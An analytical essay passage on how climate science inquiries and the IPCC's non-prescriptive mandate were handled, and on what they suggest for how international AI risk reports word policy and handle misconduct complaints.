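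The team had done its own analysis of the station data, but it did nothing comparable for tree rings, which mattered more to the critics. Some of them alleged that a few trees from the Yamal peninsula in Siberia had given several reconstructions their steep modern rise. Russell and colleagues replied that critics would have to show that another set of trees was more representative, that using it would alter a reconstruction, and that this would change the conclusions from all the reconstructions together. Nobody had shown this in a peer-reviewed paper, and only four of the twelve reconstructions in the IPCC's 2007 report used the Yamal series. That is a fair answer to the claim that the IPCC's conclusion depended on Yamal, but it left the analysis to the critics.

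### The American inquiries

Penn State investigated Mann in two stages. Three administrators dismissed the charges that he had falsified data, deleted emails or misused confidential information, and asked five professors whether he had departed from accepted practice. Vergano's *Probe clears scientists in 'Climategate'*, in *USA Today*, noted that the professors cleared him too, a week before Russell reported. They interviewed a well-known critic, the MIT meteorologist Richard Lindzen, but part of their reasoning was weak. They argued that Mann could not have won so much funding and recognition without meeting the highest standards of his profession, an argument that could also have been made for many scientists later caught cheating.

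The inspector general of the National Science Foundation, which had funded Mann, can check a university's investigation of its own staff. The inspector general's office was not satisfied that Penn State had examined the falsification charge adequately, so it did so again, interviewing critics as well as Mann. It found no evidence of misconduct. This finding is probably the best answer to the suspicion that Penn State was protecting a star professor.

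The Environmental Protection Agency had an interest in the outcome because it was defending its own finding. Its staff answered the petitioners' claims in detail. In 2012, a federal appeals court upheld both the finding and the agency's refusal to reopen it.

The Commerce Department's inspector general examined only NOAA, which is part of that department. The investigators learned from Eugene Wahl, by then at NOAA, that he had deleted his emails with Briffa. Russell's team had never established this, although its remit was much wider.

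### The critics and the second Commons report

*The Climategate Inquiries* (Montford, 2010), published by the GWPF, is the fullest attack on the British inquiries. Andrew Montford was a sceptical blogger who had written a book against Mann's reconstruction, and the think tank's chairman and director had both given evidence against CRU. Montford was therefore a party to the dispute, but his best points rest on internal university emails that he and others had obtained through FOI requests.

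A new Science and Technology Committee, formed after the election, took up some of the same complaints. On 27 October 2010 it questioned Russell, Acton and Trevor Davies, the university's pro-vice-chancellor for research, at the second of two sessions listed in UK Parliament's *University climate research* (2010). The committee reported in January 2011. UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011) records that the members had reservations about both of the university's reviews but thought it was time to make the recommended changes and "move on".

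Stringer, who was still on the committee, proposed a much harsher ending. He wrote that three investigations had left the public "without a clear understanding of whether or not the CRU science is compromised". The majority rejected his text, according to The Register (2011). Stringer was wrong about the temperature record, because Russell's test and the separate American and satellite records had answered the question, but his criticism was more justified for the tree-ring work. He later became a trustee of the GWPF.

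### Who appointed the investigators

UEA commissioned two of the three British inquiries. Universities often investigate their own staff, with good reason, since they hold the records and can discipline people. But UEA was itself accused of mishandling FOI requests, which gave it a conflict of interest. Russell showed some independence by blaming UEA's senior managers, so the conflict does not weaken his findings much.

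Doubts about independence are more damaging to Oxburgh's review. Davies, who helped assemble the panel, was a former director of CRU. Oxburgh told MPs that the hurry came from the university, which "really wanted something within a month". In passages quoted in Climate Audit's *Sci Tech Committee Again* (2011), the new committee said this could suggest that his review was not wholly independent.

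The critics also objected to individual members. Oxburgh chaired a wind-power company, Falck Renewables, and was president of a trade body for carbon capture. He said he had warned the university that people would question his independence, and that it still decided he was the best person for the job. In December 2009, Emanuel had said of the emails that "scientifically, it means nothing". He stayed on the panel, although Campbell had lost his place on the other review over a very similar remark.

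Montford's complaint about Boulton is weaker. Montford wrote that Boulton had spent much of his career alongside Jones at UEA, but Boulton left his full-time post there in 1980 and his part-time one in 1986, and said he had had no professional contact with CRU since. Notes published by the Independent Climate Change Email Review show that Boulton led the interview about tree rings, and he was still an odd choice for that role.

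Russell argued that nobody with the right expertise could have avoided forming an opinion on climate change. This is true but does not answer the objection. An investigator can accept that humans are warming the planet and still have an open mind about whether Phil Jones behaved properly. Investigators should be disqualified if they have publicly judged the accused, have recently worked with them, or have a financial stake in the result.

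Stringer had proposed putting at least one reputable sceptic on each of the university's reviews. That would have made it harder to overlook the critics' questions. It would also have meant choosing members to represent sides, and the other members could still have outvoted the sceptic, as the MPs outvoted Stringer. Having an outside body choose members from neighbouring fields seems the better remedy.

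### What they were asked to find out

Critics complained that no inquiry tested all of CRU's science. The first Commons committee left that job to Oxburgh, whose panel examined only the researchers' integrity, and Russell's terms of reference excluded the science itself. Willis later called the change in Oxburgh's task a "sleight of hand" by the university.

Russell and colleagues made the good general point that only normal scientific debate can establish whether research is valid. Seven people could not have settled twenty years of disputed work in a month, or even a year. But the critics were right that, in that case, the university should not have told Parliament that a panel would reassess the science. The new committee thought that anyone reading the university's statements would reasonably have expected a check on quality as well as honesty.

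The panel could have done a smaller scientific test. Oxburgh told the committee that CRU could not accurately reproduce all of its older reconstructions, and Davies said that CRU's scientists could do so given a few weeks. The MPs replied that they would have expected the panel to do exactly this work.

The choice of papers is another fault. Oxburgh's panel said it had selected them "on the advice of the Royal Society", Britain's national academy of science. But according to emails that Montford cites, Davies sent a list to Lord Rees, the society's president, and to the climatologist Brian Hoskins, and asked whether the university could say it had chosen the papers in consultation with the society. Rees agreed after about twenty minutes, on condition that Hoskins was happy, and said he had no relevant expertise. Hoskins replied that he did not know all the papers that might have been included,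 but that these covered the main issues. He had also been a review editor for Jones's chapter of the 2007 IPCC report, which made him a poor choice as the only expert check.

Ten of the eleven papers had already appeared in the university's evidence to Parliament. The list included Briffa's paper on Yamal and a 1990 paper by Jones that relied on disputed Chinese weather stations, so Montford went too far when he suggested that it avoided controversial papers. It did leave out the studies that combined tree rings with other proxies, which critics had attacked most and the IPCC had used. The panel was given Jones's 1990 paper but did not mention the dispute over the stations.

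Russell's worst omission was his team's failure to fully investigate the deleted emails, although the first Commons committee had asked for the matter to be settled. Acton told the new committee that the emails still existed and that nobody admitted to deleting any. The committee found it "unsatisfactory" to have only his word for this. Its members would have had more reason to complain if they had known what Wahl was telling American investigators. Climate Audit added that the university had refused an FOI request from the blog, saying it no longer held four documents attached to the emails between Wahl and Briffa.

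### Whom they heard, and what they published

The MPs had urged Russell to hold his interviews in public. He decided that hearings would add little to written evidence, which his team could check. The team published most of the submissions and notes of its interviews, but no transcripts. It interviewed none of the critics, saying that fairness required it to hear only the people it might criticise.

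That rule is a reasonable way to protect the accused, but it makes for a poor investigation. People who had spent years on CRU's papers could have told the team which answers were incomplete. Montford observed that the interview notes came out only after the report, too late for anyone to correct them. He also found that Russell and most of his colleagues had not attended the two interviews in which CRU's scientists answered questions about the evidence. On legal advice, the team withheld one submission entirely, from David Holland, whose FOI request had led Jones to ask for the deletions.

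The Commons inquiry shows that public hearings are not enough on their own. The MPs questioned Jones in public, but only briefly, and apart from Stringer they rarely pressed him. Full written records would have been more useful if critics could have read them before the report was final.

Oxburgh's panel kept no transcripts or recordings. One member, the Cambridge engineer Michael Kelly, wrote notes that came out only through an FOI request. He was puzzled that the scientists' "real humility" in their papers became confident public statements by way of the IPCC. The new committee pointed out that Kelly's notes also cleared CRU of deliberately falsifying figures. It added that readers could now take the notes out of context because the university had not published them with the other members' comments.

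### How far replication persuades

Russell's report pleased most climate scientists. Gavin and Mike (2010) called it "surprisingly thorough" on the blog RealClimate. Satter (2010), in *'Climategate' inquiry mostly vindicates scientists*, reported for the Associated Press that many in the field hoped it would calm the uproar. But Hans von Storch, a German climatologist who accepted the temperature record, said of the British inquiries, "They blew an opportunity to restore trust." He made the remark to a newspaper that August, and Montford used it as his epigraph.

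A replication by a doubter carried more weight than one by a committee. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who had publicly attacked "hide the decline", led a team that built a new land temperature record from many more stations. Some of the money came from a foundation linked to Charles Koch, an industrialist who had funded opponents of climate regulation. In October 2011 the team announced results that closely matched the existing records, and Muller said he no longer doubted them. Anthony Watts, a sceptical blogger, had promised to accept whatever the team found, but he rejected the results.

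No inquiry will convince everyone, so an inquiry should be designed for people like von Storch, who did not dispute the main findings but wanted a proper investigation, rather than for people like Watts. An outside body should appoint the investigators, who should publish their remit before they start and keep to it. They should hear both the accusers and the accused, and repeat disputed calculations where they can.

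### Who would investigate an AI assessment

Suppose leaked messages showed writers of the International AI Safety Report agreeing to leave out an inconvenient study. Under the project's published procedures, the chair settles disagreements over the text, but the procedures do not appear to include a way to handle complaints of misconduct against a writer, the secretariat or the chair.

A writer's university could investigate, as Penn State did, though it might decide that an assessment is not research and so falls outside its misconduct rules. The British government could commission an inquiry, but like UEA it would be commissioning an inquiry into work its own staff helped produce, because its AI Security Institute supplies half the secretariat. A Commons committee could question British officials. It could invite Bengio, who lives in Canada, but could not compel him to attend, and other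 governments would have no part in the inquiry.

The UN AI Panel has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, but its founding resolution does not appear to say who would investigate a member or how one could be removed. The UN's internal oversight office can investigate the secretariat's staff. Its authority over the panel's forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity, is less clear. The General Assembly appoints the members and could order an inquiry, but many of its governments have a stake in what the panel writes. The two AI bodies could not credibly investigate each other while Bengio helps to lead both.

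In 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, for an outside review of the IPCC's procedures. Academies from several countries could similarly appoint the investigators of a complaint about an AI assessment. It would be better to agree on this beforehand, since anyone who picks the investigators after a leak will face the same suspicions that UEA did.

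Replication would be harder than it was for Russell's team, because investigators would often need help from a company with an interest in the result. The AI Security Institute has the skills to run such tests, but it is part of the secretariat, so it should not check complaints about the report. A testing institute in another country could do it, if the company agreed to give it access.

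## Setting the mandate: what "policy-relevant but not prescriptive" permits

As the British inquiries were starting, the IPCC defended its methods in a statement of 2 February 2010. It said its goal was to provide information that was "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (IPCC 2010). Mahony's history of the rule, *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, points out that by 2013 the IPCC was also calling its work "policy-neutral".

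The binding text is in the Principles Governing IPCC Work, which member governments approved in Vienna on 1 October 1998. The IPCC (1998) wrote that its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", though authors may need to discuss the science, technology and economics that bear on particular policies. An author may therefore examine what a carbon tax would cost, but may not favour or oppose one. The Principles do not define "neutral" or use the terms "policy-relevant" or "policy-prescriptive". Authors must set out scientific disagreements in the report itself, while disagreements over policy go into the record of the meeting.

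Governments amended the Principles in 2003, 2006, 2012 and 2013, and are supposed to review them at least every five years. According to the IPCC, they discussed the latest review in Bangkok in March 2026 and then postponed it to future sessions.

### How assessment and negotiation came apart

The IPCC was originally asked to recommend policy. The UN General Assembly's *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), which endorsed the new panel, requested "a comprehensive review and recommendations". The recommendations were to cover ways of limiting climate change and the possible contents of a treaty. During the first assessment, one of the panel's working groups debated policy options.

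Several developing countries objected. Western scientists dominated the field, and Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, describe a fear that this would let Western countries dictate the terms of climate policy. India was among the countries that wanted negotiations held outside the panel. In December 1990 the General Assembly passed a second resolution with the same title, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1990), which created a separate negotiating committee open to every member state. By 1992 the committee had drafted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The IPCC concentrated on assessing research and promised to stay neutral.

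The rule therefore began as a settlement about who had the power to choose a remedy. Governments that distrusted one another could accept a shared account of the problem because it did not commit them to a remedy. Philosophers have since attacked the rule for assuming that scientists can keep facts apart from values. Many of their points are sound, but an Indian delegate could reject that assumption and still want governments, rather than mostly Western scientists, to write the treaty.

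### Descriptive, conditional and prescriptive sentences

One way to apply the rule is to sort sentences by what a reader must accept to agree with them. The first two examples below are based on findings in IPCC reports from 2023 and 2018.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What the writer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The planet was about 1.1°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900. | What to measure, and against which period |
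| Conditional | To keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, global carbon dioxide emissions must fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. | The goal, the acceptable risk of missing it, the models |
| Prescriptive | Governments should cut carbon dioxide emissions by 45% by 2030. | Whether the goal is worth the cost, and who should pay |

The rule permits descriptive and conditional sentences but not prescriptive ones. Someone can accept the conditional sentence and reject the prescriptive one without making a mistake about the climate. They may think the goal is too expensive, or want rich countries to cut emissions more so that poor ones can cut less.

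Readers easily overlook the condition. When the 2018 report came out, newspapers announced that the world had twelve years to prevent a catastrophe. Authors can make the condition harder to overlook by putting the goal and the number in the same sentence.

Even descriptive sentences involve choices about what matters. The figure of 1.1°C is an average over land and sea. Land alone had warmed by about 1.6°C, which is more useful to a farmer. Some words also describe and judge at the same time. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) gives the examples of "vulnerability", "risk" and "efficiency". The philosopher Ahmad Elabbar (2023) compares assessment to museum curation and argues that authors' values affect what they select and how they display it. These choices influence which true statements a minister sees first, but they don't make the temperature record a matter of opinion.

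Authors make larger choices when they summarise harm. The 1992 convention commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not define "dangerous". To help governments, IPCC authors drew the "burning embers" diagram for the 2001 assessment. Its bars turn redder as temperatures rise and the expected harm grows. One person who worked on the diagram later told an interviewer that they had made it "a bit more red than we actually had agreed on", and that everybody was exhausted from fighting about it.

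A reviewer for the US government complained that the diagram came too close to prescribing policy, while others thought it understated the danger. An American reviewer found the next version of the chapter, for the 2007 assessment, almost "theological", and a German reviewer wanted it to say more about the 2°C target. Mahony concludes that nobody can permanently settle the line between science and policy. He is right about cases like the colour of a bar, but most sentences are easier to classify, and "governments should" is clearly prescriptive.

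Report writers who make a conditional statement also have to decide what odds of success to use. In 2021 the IPCC estimated how much more carbon dioxide the world could emit, from the start of 2020, and still stay within 1.5°C. The estimate was 500 billion tonnes for an even chance of success, 400 billion for a two-in-three chance, and 300 billion for a five-in-six chance. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, those amounts would last roughly twelve, ten and seven and a half years. Science cannot determine how much risk a government should run, so the IPCC printed the figures side by side and let readers choose.

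"The optimal carbon tax is $50 a tonne" does not contain the word "should", but it leaves out the conditions it depends on, so a government that ignores it will appear to be making a mistake. In *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022), Richard Tol, an economist who has written IPCC chapters, recalls a dispute of this kind over the 1995 assessment, when Switzerland tried to exclude a chapter on models that weigh the costs of cutting emissions against the benefits. He says Swiss officials cited procedure in public, but admitted in private that they objected to using models to tell governments what the tax should be.

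Tol replies that such an analysis informs a decision without dictating it. That answers the Swiss objection only if the authors explain what they mean by "optimal", including how they weigh future costs against present ones, and show how the tax changes when those weights change.

### The choice of scenarios and metrics

Researchers study the future using scenarios, which are consistent stories about how population, economies and energy use might develop. The choice of scenario can determine much of the result before anyone runs a climate model. Tol complains that in the IPCC's main scenarios, poor countries steadily catch up with rich ones and there are no wars. He suspects that governments would not accept a report that projected stagnation or civil war in their own countries. He offers little evidence of that motive, but the omission matters because wars and slumps can change emissions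 sharply.

Critics have attacked the highest-emission scenario for the opposite reason, that it is too gloomy. It depends on a return to coal that cheap solar and wind power have made hard to imagine, yet researchers have often described it as "business as usual". In 2026, after renewed press coverage, the IPCC answered that it does not own the scenarios and that this was only one of five illustrative ones from the scientific literature. Outside researchers did build the scenarios in recent assessments, but IPCC authors chose which five to present. Tol adds that many scenario builders also hold senior positions in the IPCC.

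The choice of metric raises the same problem. A tonne of methane causes about 80 times as much warming as a tonne of carbon dioxide over twenty years, but only about 30 times as much over a century, because methane leaves the atmosphere faster. Both figures are correct, but cattle look less harmful relative to coal when a report uses the century figure.

The most bitter fight over a metric concerned the value of human life. For the 1995 assessment, economists valued health risks by how much people would pay to reduce them. Poor people can pay less, so the method gave their lives a lower value. India and other governments protested, and the chapter was disowned in the Summary for Policymakers. Tol sees this as political interference with academic work, but the report was supposed to be neutral, and governments were entitled to object to a measure that counted a death in India for less than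 one in Europe.

### Whether the word "neutral" misleads

The philosophers Matthew Brown and Joyce Havstad think the IPCC's claim to neutrality does real damage. In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, they start from the premise that institutions with public authority in a democracy should answer to the public. A private club can run itself as it likes because it has no power over anyone else. They argue that the IPCC appears to have both the authority of a public body and the independence of a club. People trust its reports because they think scientists wrote them without political influence.

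But governments help choose the authors and shape the summaries, and Brown and Havstad write that even the statement that the IPCC is neutral was a product of political negotiation. Governments can therefore influence a text that the public takes for pure science, and nobody has to answer for the value judgements in it. Brown and Havstad think it is impossible to remove politics from the process, and they want the IPCC to stop hiding it.

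The two philosophers overstate how much governments control when they write that delegates negotiate the full reports, not just the summaries, line by line. The IPCC also publishes its procedures, as they acknowledge, so "hiding" is too strong. Yet newspapers routinely present the reports as the work of scientists alone, and the word "neutral" encourages this. Mahony notes that the philosophers suggested "non-prescriptive" in a later paper as a better description of the IPCC's mandate.

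That suggestion is good because readers can check whether a report contains recommendations but not whether it is neutral. Someone who opposes carbon taxes, for example, may see bias in any chapter that discusses them. A new assessment body should promise not to recommend policies, without also claiming to be neutral, as the UN General Assembly did for its AI panel.

In *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant*, Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had worked on IPCC reports and found that they still aspired to the older ideal of value-free science. But they also felt morally responsible for how their work was used and wanted it to help policymakers, and it is hard to help them without judging what is important.

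### How much evidence is enough

An author who avoids recommendations and loaded words must still decide when the evidence for a claim is strong enough to assert it. Because evidence is never complete, authors who assert dangers too readily will raise false alarms, and those who wait too long will miss real dangers. According to what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk, the right standard of evidence depends partly on how bad each error would be. Deciding how bad an error would be is a value judgement, so value judgements are a central part of scientific work.

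Suppose a coastal town is deciding whether to build a sea wall. If it builds one and the sea does not rise much, it has wasted the cost of the wall, which we can call 1. If it does not build and the sea does rise, it loses 9 more than it would have lost with a wall. Let *p* be the probability of the damaging rise. The expected cost of a needless wall is 1 × (1 − *p*), and the expected cost of going without is 9 × *p*. Building is the better choice when

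9*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/10.

The town should therefore build if the probability is above 10%, even when the wall will probably be unnecessary. At 20%, the expected loss is 1.8 from waiting and 0.8 from building. At 5%, the losses are 0.45 and 0.95, so the town should wait. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a missed danger. If a missed danger were 99 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold would be 1%. Someone who refuses to act below 95% is acting as if a false alarm were 19 times worse than a missed danger.

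The 2007 assessment illustrates the problem. New research suggested that ice sheets might slide into the sea faster than earlier models allowed, but the authors could not agree on how fast. They left this effect out of their main projection, a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, and said so. A rough estimate of the worst case would have been more useful to an engineer designing sea walls. Later that year the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised such omissions. Mahony reports that other researchers compared a range of IPCC projections and found that the authors tended to "err on the side of least drama". They had avoided overstating the science, but had told coastal cities less about the risk.

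Defenders of value-free science reply that scientists can report the 20% probability and leave the threshold and the decision to the town. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this argument in the 1950s, and the IPCC partly follows it by attaching probabilities to many of its findings. Reporting probabilities lets people with different values use the same report. A poorer town, for which a wasted wall would be as bad as a flood, has a threshold of 50%, so it could read the same 20% and sensibly decide not to build.

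But scientists also have to judge which data and models to trust to arrive at the 20%, and each judgement could be wrong. If one reasonable set of models gives a probability of 8% and another gives 12%, a town with a threshold of 10% would wait if it saw the first figure and build if it saw the second. The scientists can report a range of 8–12%, but they still have to decide which models are good enough to include.

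The chapter *Making Uncertainties Explicit* accepts Jeffrey's ideal for fields where choices of method add little uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the figures. It concludes that climate science is not such a field. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, adds the ethical objection that scientists who keep hedging may be shirking their duty to give the public their own scientific judgement.

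These objections show that authors cannot avoid value judgements altogether, but not that reporting probabilities is pointless. The difference between 8% and 12% is decisive for a town with a threshold of 10%, but makes no difference to one whose threshold is 1% or 50%. Authors who publish a range, and explain which methods produced each end, rely much less on their own values than authors who only announce whether a danger is established. A range also satisfies Frisch because it is a judgement, unlike "more research is needed".

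A related dispute is whether to apply the same standard of evidence to every finding. A fixed, high standard is easier to defend against charges of bias. Elabbar's *Varying evidential standards as a matter of justice* treats this as a question of fairness. Researchers have studied poor countries less than rich ones, so authors who require equally strong evidence everywhere may have the least to say about the people most at risk. It is better to include weaker evidence where the stakes are high and label it clearly.

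### What could replace neutrality

Roger Pielke Jr, an American political scientist, proposed a well-known alternative in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An honest broker sets out a broad range of options and what is known about each, so that people with different values can choose for themselves, whereas an advocate tries to narrow the range to a preferred option. Open advocacy is acceptable, but Pielke warns against the "stealth issue advocate", who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

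He also argues that reporting the facts is often not enough, because it can settle a policy question only where the science is fairly certain and people share the same values. Climate policy meets neither condition.

Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired Working Group III for the 2014 assessment, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch go further. They compare the researchers who write an assessment to mapmakers and governments to navigators. In their model, researchers first define the problem together with the people affected by it. They then map several routes, each with its own goals, policies and side effects. The public debates the routes and politicians choose one. Afterwards, researchers examine what the policy did and use the results in the next assessment.

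Edenhofer and Kowarsch's proposal differs from Pielke's mainly in letting goals change along the way. They imagine a government that wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and companies respond by growing crops for fuel. The crops take over farmland and forest, which pushes up food prices and releases carbon from the soil. The government now has to add food security to its goals, and people may even decide that 2°C is not worth the consequences. An author who treated the target as fixed would have missed this. Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want the IPCC to compare worlds that are 1.5°C, 2°C and 3.5°C warmer, including the costs and side effects of each.

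The difficulty is who chooses the routes. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote a political scientist who said that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power", and they suggest involving policymakers and other interested groups in the selection. *Climate science advice and values*, a philosophy thesis, argues that this still does not solve the problem of inductive risk, because each decision involves values and the subject is too complex for politicians to make every decision. This is a sound objection to any claim that mapmaking is neutral, but a weaker one to mapmaking itself, because a reader can spot a missing route more easily than a biased conclusion.

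The philosophers Brown and Havstad want climate researchers to ask the public which values to use, build those values into their work and declare them when they publish. They expect some scientists to complain that this is a burden or that it weakens their authority, but point out that people raised similar objections to declaring conflicts of interest, which is now routine.

The comparison is imperfect because others can check a declaration that an oil company paid for a study. A statement of values agreed by more than 200 authors would probably be too vague to be useful, and readers who disagreed with it might dismiss the findings as well. In *Toward institutional neutrality in climate change science*, Burgess argues that scientific institutions in the United States have lost trust partly because the public sees them as politicised, and that they should stop taking official positions on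 contested moral questions, even if they employ scientists with strong public views.

An institution can follow both proposals. It can refuse to take sides on a carbon tax and still disclose the value judgements behind a particular number, such as the weight its authors gave to future generations. Disclosing those judgements is more useful than a general declaration of beliefs, because a reader who disagrees can ask for the number to be recalculated.

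### The dispute over carbon removal

Carbon-removal pathways are a good test of these ideas, because the IPCC recommended nothing and was still accused of steering policy. By the time of its 2014 assessment, emissions had risen so far that modellers struggled to find affordable ways of staying below 2°C. Most of the scenarios that succeeded relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. The usual method was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which hardly anyone had tried on a commercial scale. Trees or crops absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, and power stations then burn them, capture the gas and pump it underground.

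The models favoured BECCS partly because of how modellers compare costs over time. They usually look for the cheapest route and discount future costs, counting them for less the further away they are. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $1,000 of carbon removal in sixty years' time counts as about $54 today, compared with about $305 at 2%. The higher rate makes it look sensible to cut less now and remove more later. The choice of rate depends partly on how much the present generation owes to later ones, and a politician reading the summary was unlikely to know that the rate had affected the result.

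Critics such as the climate scientist Kevin Anderson and the policy researcher Oliver Geden accused the modellers of telling politicians what they wanted to hear, which was that their targets were still within reach. Pearce and Mahony say the IPCC and other advisers avoided the question of whether societies would accept devoting huge areas of land to energy crops, and played down how much the scenarios depended on the technology.

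The findings complied with the rule because they were conditional, but some of the most important conditions were hard to find. "The world can stay below 2°C at moderate cost" is misleading unless readers also learn that this requires an almost untested industry to become enormous.

A second complaint is that such scenarios can help bring about the future they describe. Mahony writes that national planners have increasingly included BECCS in their own scenarios since 2015, although it remains unproven. He discusses the work of social scientists Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen, who say the IPCC has acted as a "corridor-maker" as well as a mapmaker, because it guided governments towards a few approved routes. It is hard to know how much the IPCC contributed to the interest in BECCS, since governments that had promised to limit warming while still burning fossil fuels had their own reasons to like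 the idea.

The IPCC improved on this in its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, which set out four contrasting routes. At one extreme, people used much less energy and no BECCS. At the other, BECCS removed about 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, equal to about thirty years of emissions, and energy crops covered 7.2 million square kilometres by 2050, nearly the area of Australia. Ministers could see that heavy use of BECCS was a choice, and what it would require.

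This is close to what Pielke and Edenhofer had in mind, and it did more to correct the earlier impression than declaring the authors' values would have. Some critics were not satisfied. They also want to see scenarios in which economic growth is not an automatic goal, which modellers have only begun to explore.

Governments have since asked the IPCC for a more technical report, on methods for carbon-removal technologies. They approved its outline at a meeting in Lima, and it is due in 2027, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*. Such reports explain how countries should count emissions and removals in their national accounts. They don't recommend using any technology, but a government is more likely to pay for removals that it can count towards its target.

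### Judging what governments have already done

People who map out policy options need to know which earlier policies failed. Tol doubts that the IPCC can tell them, because governments' representatives control it. He argues that governments do not much mind hearing that their plans are too weak, since they can announce better ones, but mind a good deal more when a report shows that a policy they have already paid for did not work.

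Some of the research is embarrassing. One study that Tol cites found that 70% of households that bought a subsidised electric car would have bought one anyway. Another found that a carbon tax had reduced emissions in Finland but not in Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway or Sweden, though other researchers have found that carbon prices do work.

Tol also compared the models in the IPCC's database with studies of real carbon prices. In three of the five studies, each dollar of tax per tonne cut emissions by about 0.12%, so a $50 tax would cut them by about 6%. Of the 24 models, 21 predicted a larger effect. If further studies confirm this, previous IPCC reports were too optimistic about how cheaply governments could cut emissions, and the IPCC would have to criticise its own work as well as its members'.

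Tol has a personal stake in this criticism. He complains that the IPCC has long ignored him, and much of the research he says it neglected is in his own field. He also concedes that the 2022 assessment used evidence on past policies when it discussed whether they had worked. The assessment concluded that most evaluations of schemes such as the European Union's carbon market found that these schemes had reduced emissions. So the IPCC can evaluate past policy, at least when the findings are favourable. Tol's stronger evidence is about costs, where he says the assessment largely ignored studies of real policies and relied on models. Edenhofer and Kowarsch, who are far more sympathetic to the IPCC, also report that some governments strongly oppose evaluations of past policy.

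None of this follows from the ban on prescription. "The subsidy cost $2 billion and changed few people's choices" is a descriptive sentence, even if the minister who introduced the subsidy dislikes it. The obstacle is that officials from the governments under review approve the summary.

Tol proposes transferring control of the IPCC from foreign and environment ministries to research ministries, funding agencies or national academies of science. He believes the IPCC needed political support in its early years but has now secured it. That is optimistic, since in March 2026 governments still could not agree on the timetable for the next assessment. If academies ran the IPCC, its reports might be franker, but finance and energy ministers would find them easier to ignore.

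A smaller change would be to write the task into the mandate. Under the Principles, the IPCC assesses the risks of climate change, its impacts and the "options for adaptation and mitigation", which seems to refer more to future choices than to past ones. Founders of a new body could add that authors should assess whether existing policies have achieved their stated aims. The founders should add this at the start, before any government knows which of its policies will look bad.

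## Writing about policy in AI risk reports

Both AI bodies promise not to recommend policies, but in different words. Bengio and colleagues write that the 2026 International AI Safety Report "does not make specific policy recommendations", which leaves room for general ones. In its resolution, the UN General Assembly asked its panel for a report that was "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) repeated this promise in its preliminary report of July 2026 and added a larger one, that its mandate was "strictly scientific, non-political". The resolution does not use those words, and they are as hard for readers to check as the IPCC's "neutral".

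### Sorting the sentences

The distinction between descriptive, conditional and prescriptive sentences works as well for AI as for climate. Here are eight examples, four from each report.

| Report | Sentence | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Report | In 2025, "12 companies published or updated their Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" | Descriptive | Within the rule |
| AI Safety Report | Open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released" | Descriptive | Within the rule |
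| AI Safety Report | Developers can make systems more robust "by layering multiple safeguards" | Conditional | Within the rule |
| AI Safety Report | "to realise their full potential, risks must be effectively managed" | Conditional | Leans |
| UN AI Panel | "Danish data show near-zero effects on employment, hours or wages" | Descriptive | Within the rule |
| UN AI Panel | "Rapid and coordinated international action on shared standards could mitigate risks" | Conditional | Within the rule |
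| UN AI Panel | "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" | Prescriptive | Outside the rule |
| UN AI Panel | AI agents are "a step change that demands action" | Prescriptive | Outside the rule |

The sentences about company frameworks, open-weight models and layered safeguards come from the part of the executive summary that summarises the risk-management chapter. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer cannot take it back. Bengio and colleagues add that such models bring large research and commercial benefits, especially to people with few resources. A minister who wants to restrict open-weight models and one who wants to subsidise them could both accept this account.

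"Risks must be effectively managed" is harder to classify. It sounds like an order, but it depends on a condition stated just before it, that people want AI to reach its full potential. The report's reason is that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption, which is a factual claim that could be wrong. The report also says that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week while most risk management was still voluntary, so adoption had not obviously suffered. The sentence also rules out almost no policies. A government that trusts companies to police themselves and one that licenses every large model would both say they were managing the risks effectively.

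The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI departed from the rule more often. It wrote that AI agents demand action, then usefully observed that institutions designed for software with a human in the loop do not suit systems that can cause harm without one. A reader could agree with that observation and still prefer to wait. The panel's statement that "legal incentives are needed" goes further, because it names a policy instrument. Pressure from insurers or large customers might also lead companies to build safer chatbots, and the panel did not compare these options. Just before that statement, it had argued against banning children from generative AI, because a ban would interfere with educational and medical uses and would not protect adults. Both points are reasonable, but the panel gave only drawbacks, and a parent who favours a ban would want to know what harms it might prevent.

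Another sentence calls for rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to ensure that people "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". This cannot have been meant literally, because it would prohibit a whole class of AI, perhaps including models already on sale.

The panel also wrote that governments already have most of the policy instruments they need, and that the open question is how to apply them. Yet it had counted more than 40 types of instrument and found that people rarely measure whether they work. Its list of evidence gaps described the evidence of their effectiveness as "thin". Nobody can know whether governments have most of the instruments they need without knowing what the existing ones do.

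Most of these sentences would be easy to fix. Instead of writing that agents demand action, the panel could have written, "If governments want someone to answer for whatever an AI agent does, rules that assume a human approves each step will not be enough." This version keeps the finding and states the goal it depends on. Haste probably explains some of the lapses, since the panel first met in person in April and published on 1 July.

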